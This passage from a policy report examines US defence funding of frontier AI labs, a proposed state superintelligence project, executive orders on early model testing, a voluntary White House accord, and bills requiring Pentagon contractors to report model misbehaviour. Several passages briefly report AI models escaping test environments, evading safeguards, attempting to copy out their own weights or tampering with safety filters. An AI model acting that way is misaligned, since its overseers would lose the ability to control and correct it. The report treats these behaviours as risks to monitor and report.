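| xAI | Understand the universe | Lawful use, reportedly with some agreed safeguards | $200 million | Agreed in February 2026 |
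| Reflection AI | Open superintelligence | None published | None | Announced in May 2026 |

Anthropic's safety mission did not earn it a higher contract ceiling than xAI's, and the company owed its early classified access largely to Palantir. After February 2026, companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms gained access, while Anthropic lost it after refusing them.

Anthropic had both a safety mission and restrictions, so it is harder to tell whether the Pentagon objected to the mission or only to the restrictions. In 2018 Google had no safety mission but turned down Pentagon work because of its new principles, so a company can lose defence business over its restrictions whatever its mission. The Pentagon let Google's contract expire and later gave the company more work, whereas it tried to punish Anthropic. That difference may have more to do with the officials in charge, and how much they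 had come to depend on Claude, than with the two companies' missions.

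## A state superintelligence project, and government access to private models

The Pentagon's known payments to AI labs have bought trials, tools and advice. Developing superintelligence would cost far more, and three American documents from 2024 and 2025 predict or propose a government-organised effort to build it. These documents are the best support for the claim that labs aiming at superintelligence will receive large defence funding. In 2026 the government took the much cheaper step of asking labs to let its experts examine new models before other partners get them.

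### Three versions of the project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until the company fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, he had written an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security. In June 2024 he published a series of essays forecasting a government-led project. He extrapolated from trends in "effective compute", which combines raw computing power with algorithmic efficiency, and concluded that superintelligence might well arrive before 2030. He predicted that some time between late 2026 and 2028 a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would go up at record speed. He thought the labs might end up in a relationship with the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and that officials would not need to seize them.

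The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in its annual report of November 2024. It recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That definition is close to superintelligence. The commission wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts and provide money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating. Of the three documents, this one best fits the claim about defence funding, because the commission wanted the state to pay the companies.

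Jeremie Harris and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project* the following April, after a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. They focused on how such a project could work and how it might fail. They raised the options of nationalising the labs or contracting them to support government research, and wanted much better security whether or not the project went ahead.

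### Spies, China and control

Harris and Harris base much of their argument on espionage against the labs. People inside the labs told them that foreign states regularly stole model weights, and one researcher described a running joke that the lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. They also argue that American agencies are not allowed to spy secretly on American companies but Chinese agencies can, so the Chinese government may know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does. In that case, the United States has no lead to protect until it secures the labs. In 2024, Aschenbrenner made much the same argument about weak security.

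Most of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews. The public cases that *America's Superintelligence Project* cites include a former Google engineer who passed trade secrets to Chinese firms and a Chinese hacking group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff. These cases show that people working for China try hard and sometimes succeed, but not that they have penetrated every frontier lab.

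Poor security at the labs would not by itself justify state funding. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that executives understood the danger but expected at most "a slap on the wrist" for poor security, whereas they would lose their power if they fell behind. If that is right, legal security requirements with serious penalties would change their behaviour at much lower public cost than a national project. A national project could also struggle to find staff. Harris and Harris count the many Chinese nationals at American labs as a security risk, but a project that excluded them would lose a large part of the workforce it needed.

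The commission's recommendation is based on rivalry with China and doesn't mention espionage or keeping the AI under control. Harris and Harris also see China as a serious competitor, citing its infrastructure plans worth about $250 billion, adjusted for local prices. But they warn that when an American lab comes close to superintelligence, Chinese spies could copy what they need, saboteurs could slow the lab down, and Chinese companies could finish the work. A simple race would increase this danger, because money that speeds up a lab with poor security would also speed up China. They therefore want security first, and warn that secure buildings and supply chains take years to establish.

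Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead because a country well ahead of its rivals would have time to stop and fix a dangerous fault in its AI, while one barely ahead would be tempted to carry on. The argument holds only if the leader would stop, and a project founded to win a race may find that difficult.

In this debate, "control" can refer to who gives the AI orders or to whether it obeys anyone. On the first, Aschenbrenner thought it wrong for a start-up to command something so powerful, and Harris and Harris want safeguards that prevent any one person or small group from using it unchecked. On the second, *America's Superintelligence Project* accepts that superintelligence may be impossible to control meaningfully. State ownership would address who gives the orders by placing the system under public authority, but it would do little to make the AI obey. Because of this danger, some researchers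 instead propose an international agreement to stop anyone building superintelligence until it is safe.

The case for a state project depends mainly on security and command, rather than on a shortage of private money. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or somewhat more than $30 billion in today's money. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in a single round (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to buying and leasing computing and other goods, which is close to the cost of Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster, though spread over several years and many sites. Aschenbrenner himself expected companies to be able to finance enormous clusters. A government can pursue both security and command through law without paying for the computers.

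### Would rivals sabotage it?

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued against a state project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argued that rivals would have reason to stop such a project, because the state running it could dominate everyone else if it won the race, or endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI. Rivals could start with spying and covert hacking to spoil the training of a model, and in an extreme case attack the data centres with missiles.

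Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name copies mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. Here, each side threatens to disable the other's AI before it becomes dominant. They argue that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke this response, and that its backers wrongly assume China would not try to stop America from gaining a permanent advantage.

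*America's Superintelligence Project* unintentionally supports this objection. Harris and Harris want the project to work from the start with offensive intelligence operations that disrupt similar projects abroad, and they want new AI capabilities to go quickly into those operations. A Chinese official who read the plan would have good reason to fear the project well before it produced a superintelligence. Harris and Harris expect China to sabotage a leading American lab anyway, so the disagreement is over whether better defences would allow the project to survive the sabotage.

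One weakness of the objection is that a country afraid of American superintelligence has little reason to care who owns it. If China would attack a government project, it might also attack a private lab at the same stage. Government ownership probably still increases the danger, because it signals military intent and may gather the most important work at one site. Commercial data centres, by contrast, also serve hospitals, banks and foreign customers, so bombing one would disrupt them too.

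Deterrence also works only if rivals know when to act. Satellites can detect a huge data centre but not a new algorithm, and a lab might need less computing power than observers expect. Safe Superintelligence's staff of about 50 would be much harder to assess than a trillion-dollar cluster. A rival that misjudged the moment could start a needless war with a nuclear power. These problems make it hard to predict what China would do, but they don't make a crash project safer, since a frightened government with poor information may act too early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore give a good reason not to announce a race, but their forecast of sabotage isn't reliable.

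Their approach would also require public spending, but most of the money would presumably go to intelligence agencies, military hackers and inspectors, and little to AI labs. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's centre, recommends offensive cyber capabilities that could deter rivals, better intelligence on foreign AI, checks on the location of advanced chips, and stronger enforcement of export controls.

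Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer and has a commercial interest in labs staying private. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), he warns that superintelligence is coming soon and finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits.

### Secrets without a state takeover

Another objection comes from the history of military technology. Modern armies depend on electricity, steel, computers and jet engines, but governments buy most of these from private industries that also serve everyone else. Governments keep only the last few stages of production secret. A foreign engineer who understands electricity still can't build a stealth bomber without the blueprints. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of their production, from the fuel to the finished bomb.

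If AI is more like electricity, a government can let private labs build general models and combine them in secret with its own data, tools and plans. The American armed forces have worked this way so far. The Maven targeting system ran on Claude, which was also available to the public in a commercial version, while the military's data and targets stayed on classified networks. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it replaced Claude with other companies' models. Because officials can swap the model within seven months, it looks much more like electricity than like a bomb design.

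The comparison works less well for a model that is dangerous with hardly any additions. An AI that can find unknown flaws in common software is immediately useful to a hacker who obtains it. Anthropic's Mythos showed how serious this could be, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the order of June 2026 as partly a response to such models. Keeping the military's own data secret would not protect the country from someone who stole such a model.

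A superintelligence that could plan and carry out an operation on its own would be even less like electricity. The argument is therefore strong for today's models in staff work and targeting, but weaker for the systems that Aschenbrenner and the commission had in mind. Even then, a government could impose special security rules on a few dangerous models without taking over the rest of the industry.

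### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the mission's purpose is to speed up science. The order put the Department of Energy in charge of linking the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories. Researchers will use these resources to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and help run experiments.

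In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. These were memoranda of understanding, which record an intention to work together but usually do not commit money. The companies bring models, chips and engineers, and the state has laboratories, unusual data and some of the world's fastest computers.

The mission has a defence side, because the national laboratories include the three that design nuclear weapons and the order covers national security as well as energy and discovery. The main difference from Aschenbrenner's project is that the AI labs keep developing their general models with private money, on their own premises, while the government builds scientific tools around those models. This is close to the electricity model. An AI lab could still gain more from working with scarce scientific data,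 or on a government supercomputer, than from a modest grant.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump cancelled plans to sign an order on advanced AI at an event with technology executives on 21 May. The draft would have invited labs to give the government 90 days of early access to new models. The Washington Times (2026) reports that companies feared the order would delay their products and the sharing of models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. It adds that others attributed the opposition to Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, while OpenAI reportedly supported the draft. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*).

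On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May, so the shorter period seems to have been the industry's main gain. The full text, Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following arrangements:

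1. Agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. A lab may ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify.
4. A lab may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
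5. The lab and the government may choose those partners together, for instance to help companies that run power or water systems fix their software first.

The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not to the public, so if a lab lets selected companies use a model for two months before selling it widely, officials could see it three months before ordinary customers. But "up to 30 days" could also mean a single day. The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

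Labs had already agreed to give the government similar access. On 5 May the administration announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, had voluntary agreements with several leading developers, according to the consultancy EY. The June order gave a larger role to the NSA, whose classified tests can draw on methods that a civilian body might not be allowed to see. The defence establishment therefore learns more about the labs' work, even when a lab has no defence contract.

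Labs can benefit from giving the government access to their models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says the government has resources that no private firm can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computers and experts in nuclear, chemical and biological defence. An NSA tester may know how a foreign intelligence service attacks networks, and so notice a danger that the lab's own staff would miss. Under the order, agencies may share their assessments with developers. A lab therefore has a reason to hand over a model without payment, especially if it fears that releasing the model might cause serious harm.

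The order contains little about funding, and the only cost it assigns specifically to the Pentagon is that of publishing it. Trump told his budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes could support developers of AI that detects software flaws. A frontier lab could apply, but so could a university or a small security company. He also told officials to help agencies, rural hospitals, small banks and local utilities get access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. That could bring labs paying customers, though the order creates no budget for it.

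The arrangements were due by 1 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and left with a new voluntary framework. The government kept the framework private, and smaller labs were unhappy about it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", while large technology companies suggested ideas that would keep federal contracts coming. Companies were evidently considering sales as well as safety. But without the text, outsiders can't tell how much access the labs promised or whether any of them expected something specific in return.

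### The order and the accord of 29 September

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". It contains no programme to build superintelligence. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that the new term covers everything the existing legal definition of AI does. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set, so it would seem to cover a program that recommends films.

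The order does not change existing contracts, grants or regulations. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a proper definition of the term for Congress. That period ended on 28 November. On 6 December, Giella found that the meaning was still causing confusion and that some agencies still used the old term.

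The change makes public funding of superintelligence harder to track. Wiley expects the new term to spread to solicitations, the documents in which agencies invite companies to bid for work. A future Pentagon contract for "super intelligence" might therefore pay for software that sorts invoices, so the term alone will not show that the government is funding superintelligence in the usual sense.

The same day, Trump and leaders of six companies signed a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Anthropic's Amodei, Google's Pichai, xAI's Musk, Meta's Zuckerberg, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Safe Superintelligence did not sign. Stanciuc describes the signed pages as part of the executive order, but Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) treats the two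 as separate.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the terms in detail. Companies that train and release frontier models agree to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems.
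2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later. The reported terms don't give the government access to any model or mention payment. The outside evaluator could be a private firm, and those terms don't require it to send its findings to a government agency.

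Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached systems outside their tests. According to Basu, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Both can be right, because the companies made specific promises but nobody can enforce them in court.

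Amodei signed four days after an appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts. The White House was evidently willing to make a safety agreement with a company the Pentagon refused to buy from. This fits the earlier evidence that officials objected more to Anthropic's restrictions on military use than to safety work itself.

### Knowledge without funding

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements already gave officials access to the labs' best models and briefings on what was coming, for about $2 million per lab at signing. Under the June order, the government can learn some of the same things from any willing lab without paying. The table lists the main reasons a state might fund superintelligence and how far early access satisfies each one.

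| What the state may want | What early access provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| To know what new models can do | Classified tests of cyber ability | Other abilities, and models that labs never offer for testing |
| To use the models | A limited period for examination | A licence for everyday work |
| To decide who gets them first | A say in choosing trusted partners | Power to block a release |
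| To keep secrets from spies | Rules for protecting models shared with the government | Security inside the labs |
| To command a superintelligence | Nothing | Legal authority or ownership |
| To make sure an American lab builds one | Nothing | Money, if private investors stop paying |

Early access is most useful for reducing the government's ignorance about the labs, which was one of the main complaints in *America's Superintelligence Project*. A former lab researcher told Harris and Harris that the government didn't really know what was happening in the labs, and that staff were not allowed to talk to it. A government that can test each new model before release can find out roughly how capable the released models are without owning a lab or paying for its computers, so the case for large payments for this purpose is now considerably weaker.

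But the order may not cover the models that matter most for superintelligence. The 30-day period ends when a lab shares a model with partners, so it would never begin if a lab kept its strongest model to itself and used it to design the next one. Harris and Harris worried about this kind of automated research. Safe Superintelligence has never released a model, so the arrangement may not reveal much about its work. A lab may choose to discuss an unreleased model with the government, but a lab with something to hide doesn't have to.

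It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. Labs have seen what the Pentagon did to Anthropic after the company refused a contract term, and some of them sell to the same government that wants to test their models. There is no public evidence that officials have threatened anyone over testing, but a lab with a large federal business would think carefully before declining, so the government may get more cooperation than the order requires.

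Access could increase government spending on finished models. An agency that tests a model for a month may decide it needs to keep using it. The NSA was already using an early version of Mythos in April, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But buying a finished model, even at a high price, is different from paying a lab to invent superintelligence. The government would be one customer among many, and the lab's investors would still have carried the risk that the research would fail.

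Early tests might also bring a state project closer. Aschenbrenner expected officials to act after a demonstration or accident convinced them of what AI could do, and NSA testers are now well placed to see such a demonstration first. If they found a model that could cripple a country's power grid, they would probably recommend guards, secrecy and legal control within days. Large government payments to a lab would be a separate decision, and harder to justify while private investors were still willing to fund it. Such payments would make more sense if those investors pulled out, or if the government forbade the lab to sell its best model commercially, leaving it with enormous costs and the government as its only customer.

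## The 2026 Senate bill and the setting of military AI rules by contract

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require the Pentagon to keep checking the companies that sell it frontier AI. An insider threat is a danger from someone who already has access, such as an employee who copies a model's weights for a foreign government.

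Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, sets out the main terms. The defense secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. Those companies would have to:

- describe their security practices and who has access to their models' weights and training;
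- disclose thefts, sabotage and "concerning" behaviour, such as a model evading its safeguards or acting without a prompt;
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete;
- report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of realising that the problem is serious.

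The secretary would also write voluntary security guidance for contractors. Representative Jackson of Texas had proposed only the guidance in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The guidance would cover staff vetting, access controls and monitoring.

The two sponsors seem to want the bill for different reasons. Banks told Vincent that adversaries were trying to steal American technology. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes his particular concern about Chinese nationals working at US labs. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails".

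The bill had not become law by 8 December 2026. Its most likely route was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, and Fox reports that Banks had worked on reporting language for that act. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the 2027 act. Their announcement did not list its provisions or mention the reporting rules. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House released its own version that day and that differences remained between the two.

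### Who the bill would cover

The four labs with 2025 agreements would pass the $100 million threshold if officials count a contract's ceiling, but not if they count only the money committed at signing. Reflection AI and Safe Superintelligence, which have no known Pentagon funding, may fall below it.

Gillibrand's earlier and broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), had no such threshold and covered any company that develops or provides a frontier model for the Pentagon. PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, shows that the bill already had the 72-hour and seven-day deadlines. Reportable incidents included a model's attempt to copy out its own weights, tampering with safety filters, and undisclosed automated research towards more powerful AI. Reports of such research could have alerted officials to models that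 a lab had kept internal, which the executive order of June 2026 may miss.

The June bill would also have controlled how the Pentagon uses AI. Before deploying a "high-consequence" application, such as support for lethal targeting, the department would have needed realistic testing, a legal review and written approval from an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior. It would normally have had to notify Congress 15 days beforehand. In *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, a critic named González objected that Emil Michael, as an under secretary, could give that approval himself. This is a weakness, though a signed approval would at least show who was responsible if something went wrong.

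As Vincent describes it, the October bill keeps the reporting duties but leaves out these controls. It would help the Pentagon learn whether a supplier was insecure or its model had misbehaved, but it would not regulate what soldiers may ask the model to do.

### Limits negotiated one supplier at a time

Congress has legislated on military AI, but mostly on narrow matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists rules on cybersecurity training, energy use by data centres on military bases, and AI systems that the Pentagon may not acquire. General law, such as the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes, applies to the armed forces whatever software they use, but it largely does not address new capabilities such as combining millions of purchased records into profiles.

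According to ML Strategies, a lobbying firm, a 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, forbids national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This wording does not forbid the lawful analysis of purchased data, which Anthropic had wanted to rule out. A president can also revoke a memorandum without Congress's approval.

Any further limits therefore depend on contracts, which differ between suppliers and are largely secret. The parties can also amend them at short notice, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did with their wording on surveillance.

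Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, so its contract requirements can become rules for the industry in practice. The General Services Administration has since drafted a clause for civilian purchases that would stop AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of a supplier's own policies. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) accepts that the clause addresses real problems, including weak rights to leave a supplier, but thinks it combines too many demands.

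### Why contracts are weak rules

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, calls the current arrangement "regulation by contract". In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, she argues that procurement law was never meant to settle questions about surveillance or lethal targeting. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and the public has no part in writing it.

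She is most persuasive on what happens when the government breaks a limit. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that objects must usually keep working and claim compensation later. A ruling may come months or years after the disputed use, and normally awards money. Prototype agreements fall outside the law that governs those claims, so a lab has only the dispute procedure it negotiated. Cancelling the contract doesn't help much either, because the use has happened by then.

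A lab may not be a party to the government contract that covers the use of its model. Claude reached classified users through Palantir's platform, so some of the relevant terms may have been in a commercial agreement between Palantir and Anthropic. The government also buys some AI as ordinary commercial software. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that each way of buying divides rights and bargaining power differently. Outsiders can't tell whether a published red line is enforceable unless they know which kind of contract applies.

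Tillipman thinks that technical controls, such as OpenAI's filters, may be the best protection available because they can stop a use before it happens. But she reads Hegseth's AI strategy as a sign that the Pentagon would expect a lawful use to take priority over a filter that blocked it.

The procurement system behind these contracts is also getting weaker. The administration is cutting procurement requirements that no statute demands, so more depends on each negotiation. Retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking the workforce that manages federal purchases. *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that this gives officials more power to waive rules but leaves them less able to use it well.

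Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions. A statute would apply to every supplier, voters could read it, and the Pentagon could not quickly rewrite it. It would not remove every problem she describes, because officials would still be the first to interpret it and a court might still rule too late.

### Dependence that began before AI

Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the problem goes beyond the wording of contracts. During the Second World War, government planners decided how industry would produce weapons, allocated scarce materials, and set prices and wages. The government began outsourcing more of its technology development in the late 1970s, did so faster in the 1980s and 1990s, and lost much of its own ability to build weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Officials expected competition to make technology cheaper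 and better, but the industry consolidated and costs didn't fall.

Their best evidence is Maven. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the United States and its allies. The platform combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open internet with the models that analyse it. Toh and Mullins also link to a report that the Navy could not move a custom cloud system off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it.

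They are less convincing about Claude. In October 2026 they wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, citing reports of difficulty from March. By then, Michael and Palantir's technology chief, who had much more recent information, had described the move away from Claude as nearly or fully finished.

Privatisation also doesn't fully explain why the Pentagon depends on frontier labs. Private investors and customers have paid most of the cost of these models, and the government never had a comparable programme to privatise. Privatisation better explains why the Pentagon rents the platform around the models and has so few people who can check how they work. Toh and Mullins accept that the Pentagon should keep buying commercial technology, but they want it to pay for its own experts and regain control of key AI infrastructure, starting with the data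 systems.

### Speed, competition and elected government

Contracts have the advantage of speed, since the parties can change one within days, whereas the October bill would give officials 180 days just to write the reporting rules. According to the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement*, a buyer can also influence a system's design, while the legal review of a new weapon covers only whether using it would be lawful. Before anyone deploys a system, a contract can require particular tests, records or ways to switch it off.

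This is a good argument for putting detailed technical requirements in contracts, but it doesn't show that the basic limits belong there. The Lieber Institute describes procurement as a way to turn legal and policy aims into specifications, and someone still has to choose those aims.

The Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence act would require competition for AI hardware and cloud services and favour technology from several vendors, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*. Such competition protects the Pentagon from depending on one supplier. The bill would also stop contractors from using Pentagon information to train their commercial products.

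But a buyer's interests differ from those of the people a usage restriction is meant to protect. In a staff meeting that Tillipman quotes, Altman predicted that another lab, probably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." A lab that expects this has a reason to ask for weaker restrictions. That expectation is reasonable, since Anthropic lost its Pentagon work, though there is no direct evidence that any particular lab dropped a restriction because of a rival. Competition can therefore give the Pentagon better models under contracts that protect the public less.

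Michael is right that one private company should not set the military's rules, but this doesn't mean the Pentagon should settle them in private negotiations. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarises Daniel Castro's view that Congress should decide questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons, rather than leaving them to executive pressure or private contracts. That view fits Michael's own account of how military rules should be made.

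There are signs that Congress might do so. Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, according to Just Security. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Senator Elissa Slotkin said she expected the defence bill to include her limits on using AI to kill without human authorisation, spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's text would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

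Congress is not always the stricter party, however. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, warned that an earlier defence bill would weaken tests of whether products worked as contractors promised and roll back disclosures that help officials understand what those products cost. A new limit on military AI would be much less useful if the Pentagon could not test whether its systems complied with it.

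### What attracts AI firms to defence work

The argument over contracts also affects which companies will sell to the Pentagon. Bowne (2023) studied this in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* by asking the people who make business decisions at AI firms. The study, a doctoral thesis from the University of Adelaide, appeared online in October 2025 but is based on research between 2019 and 2023.

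Bowne surveyed firms that varied in size, maturity, location and defence experience, then interviewed some of the participants about the reasons for their answers. The questions covered barriers such as cost and slow contract awards, the importance of contributing to national security, and whether defence work might damage a firm's business or image. Bowne also asked whether firms trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically and how they felt about lethal uses of their technology.

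Bowne's main finding is that AI firms saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite how it buys. Bowne concludes that contract law and procurement practice are among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Firms preferred contracts they could negotiate quickly and adjust as the work progressed, and disliked fixed requirements and unfamiliar regulations. Bowne therefore recommends wider use of "other transactions", the legal form of the 2025 agreements with four labs.

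These findings should be read with some caution. Bowne was serving in the armed forces and worked at an AI centre run by the Air Force and MIT, so executives who disliked the military may have been less willing to take part. The sample also represents the AI industry in general rather than today's frontier labs. When Bowne finished the thesis, Safe Superintelligence, xAI and Reflection AI did not exist, and OpenAI still banned military use. Executives whose firms need their next contract to survive will also see the Pentagon differently from those at companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

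Later events partly fit the thesis. Four frontier labs accepted prototype agreements that committed very little money, so flexible terms and access to the customer were probably part of the attraction. But Anthropic and the Pentagon split over how the military could use Claude, and a quicker or simpler contract would not have resolved that dispute.

Bowne and Tillipman also draw opposite lessons from the same kind of contract. Its negotiable terms attract AI firms, but they also leave important limits on use to private bargaining. Congress could reduce this conflict by setting those limits in law and leaving price, intellectual property and testing schedules to the parties. Labs would then know the limits before they bid, and a rival could not win the work by offering to drop them.

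### How each side comes to depend on the other

After a lab and the Pentagon sign a contract, each starts to adapt to the other. The table separates the steps supported by documents or reporting from those that are mostly inference.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A lab adapts models for military users | Documented: Anthropic built Claude Gov |
| A lab provides engineers with security clearances | Documented: OpenAI places them with government users |
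| A lab changes its rules to suit the customer | The changes are documented; how far defence work caused them is partly inferred |
| A lab finds the customer hard to give up | Inferred, and weak for the largest labs |
| The Pentagon builds a model into its systems | Documented: Claude became part of Maven |
| The Pentagon needs months to change models | Documented: replacing Claude took about seven months |
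| The Pentagon accepts terms it dislikes because it needs the model | Inferred, and Anthropic's case is evidence against it |

A lab's dependence starts when it spends money on things that are useful mainly to one customer. Security approvals take time, cleared engineers are scarce, and a model that refuses less with classified material has few other buyers. A manager who has paid for all this has a reason to protect the contract, and staff who work with soldiers every day may come to see military needs as their own. Nobody has shown how much this affects decisions at the largest labs, which have plenty of other revenue. The pressure is probably much stronger at a small company that sells mainly to the armed forces.

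The October bill could deepen this effect because the people who train a general model and guard its weights usually serve both military and civilian users. A lab that had to report who can reach those weights might change its access rules or hiring for the whole company, even if the Pentagon provided less than 1 per cent of its revenue. Banks's concern about Chinese nationals suggests that such changes might affect them in particular, although the effect on hiring is only an inference.

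The reports could also give officials new power over a lab. If a lab reported honestly that a model had evaded its safeguards, that might help the lab and the Pentagon fix a shared problem. After the appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion, officials might also use the same report to support a finding that the supplier was a risk. Labs would be more willing to report fully if the rules made clear that officials would use the information mainly to fix faults, except where a lab had hidden something or been reckless.

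The government becomes more dependent on a model as engineers connect it to other software and commanders learn when to trust it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until a replacement was ready. The report is evidence of how much commanders relied on the model. But officials also responded by bringing in more suppliers, so a lab can't assume that a dependent customer will accept its terms.

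The Pentagon would probably find it harder to change its platform, Maven, than to change the model. When it replaced Claude, Maven's data, connections and trained users stayed in place. Replacing Maven might mean moving all of those at once, though nobody has tried it. This makes the data systems that Toh and Mullins want the government to control especially important. If the Pentagon held its data in a form other companies' software could use, it could change platforms as well as models, but it would have to pay for the engineers and maintenance it now leaves largely to Palantir.
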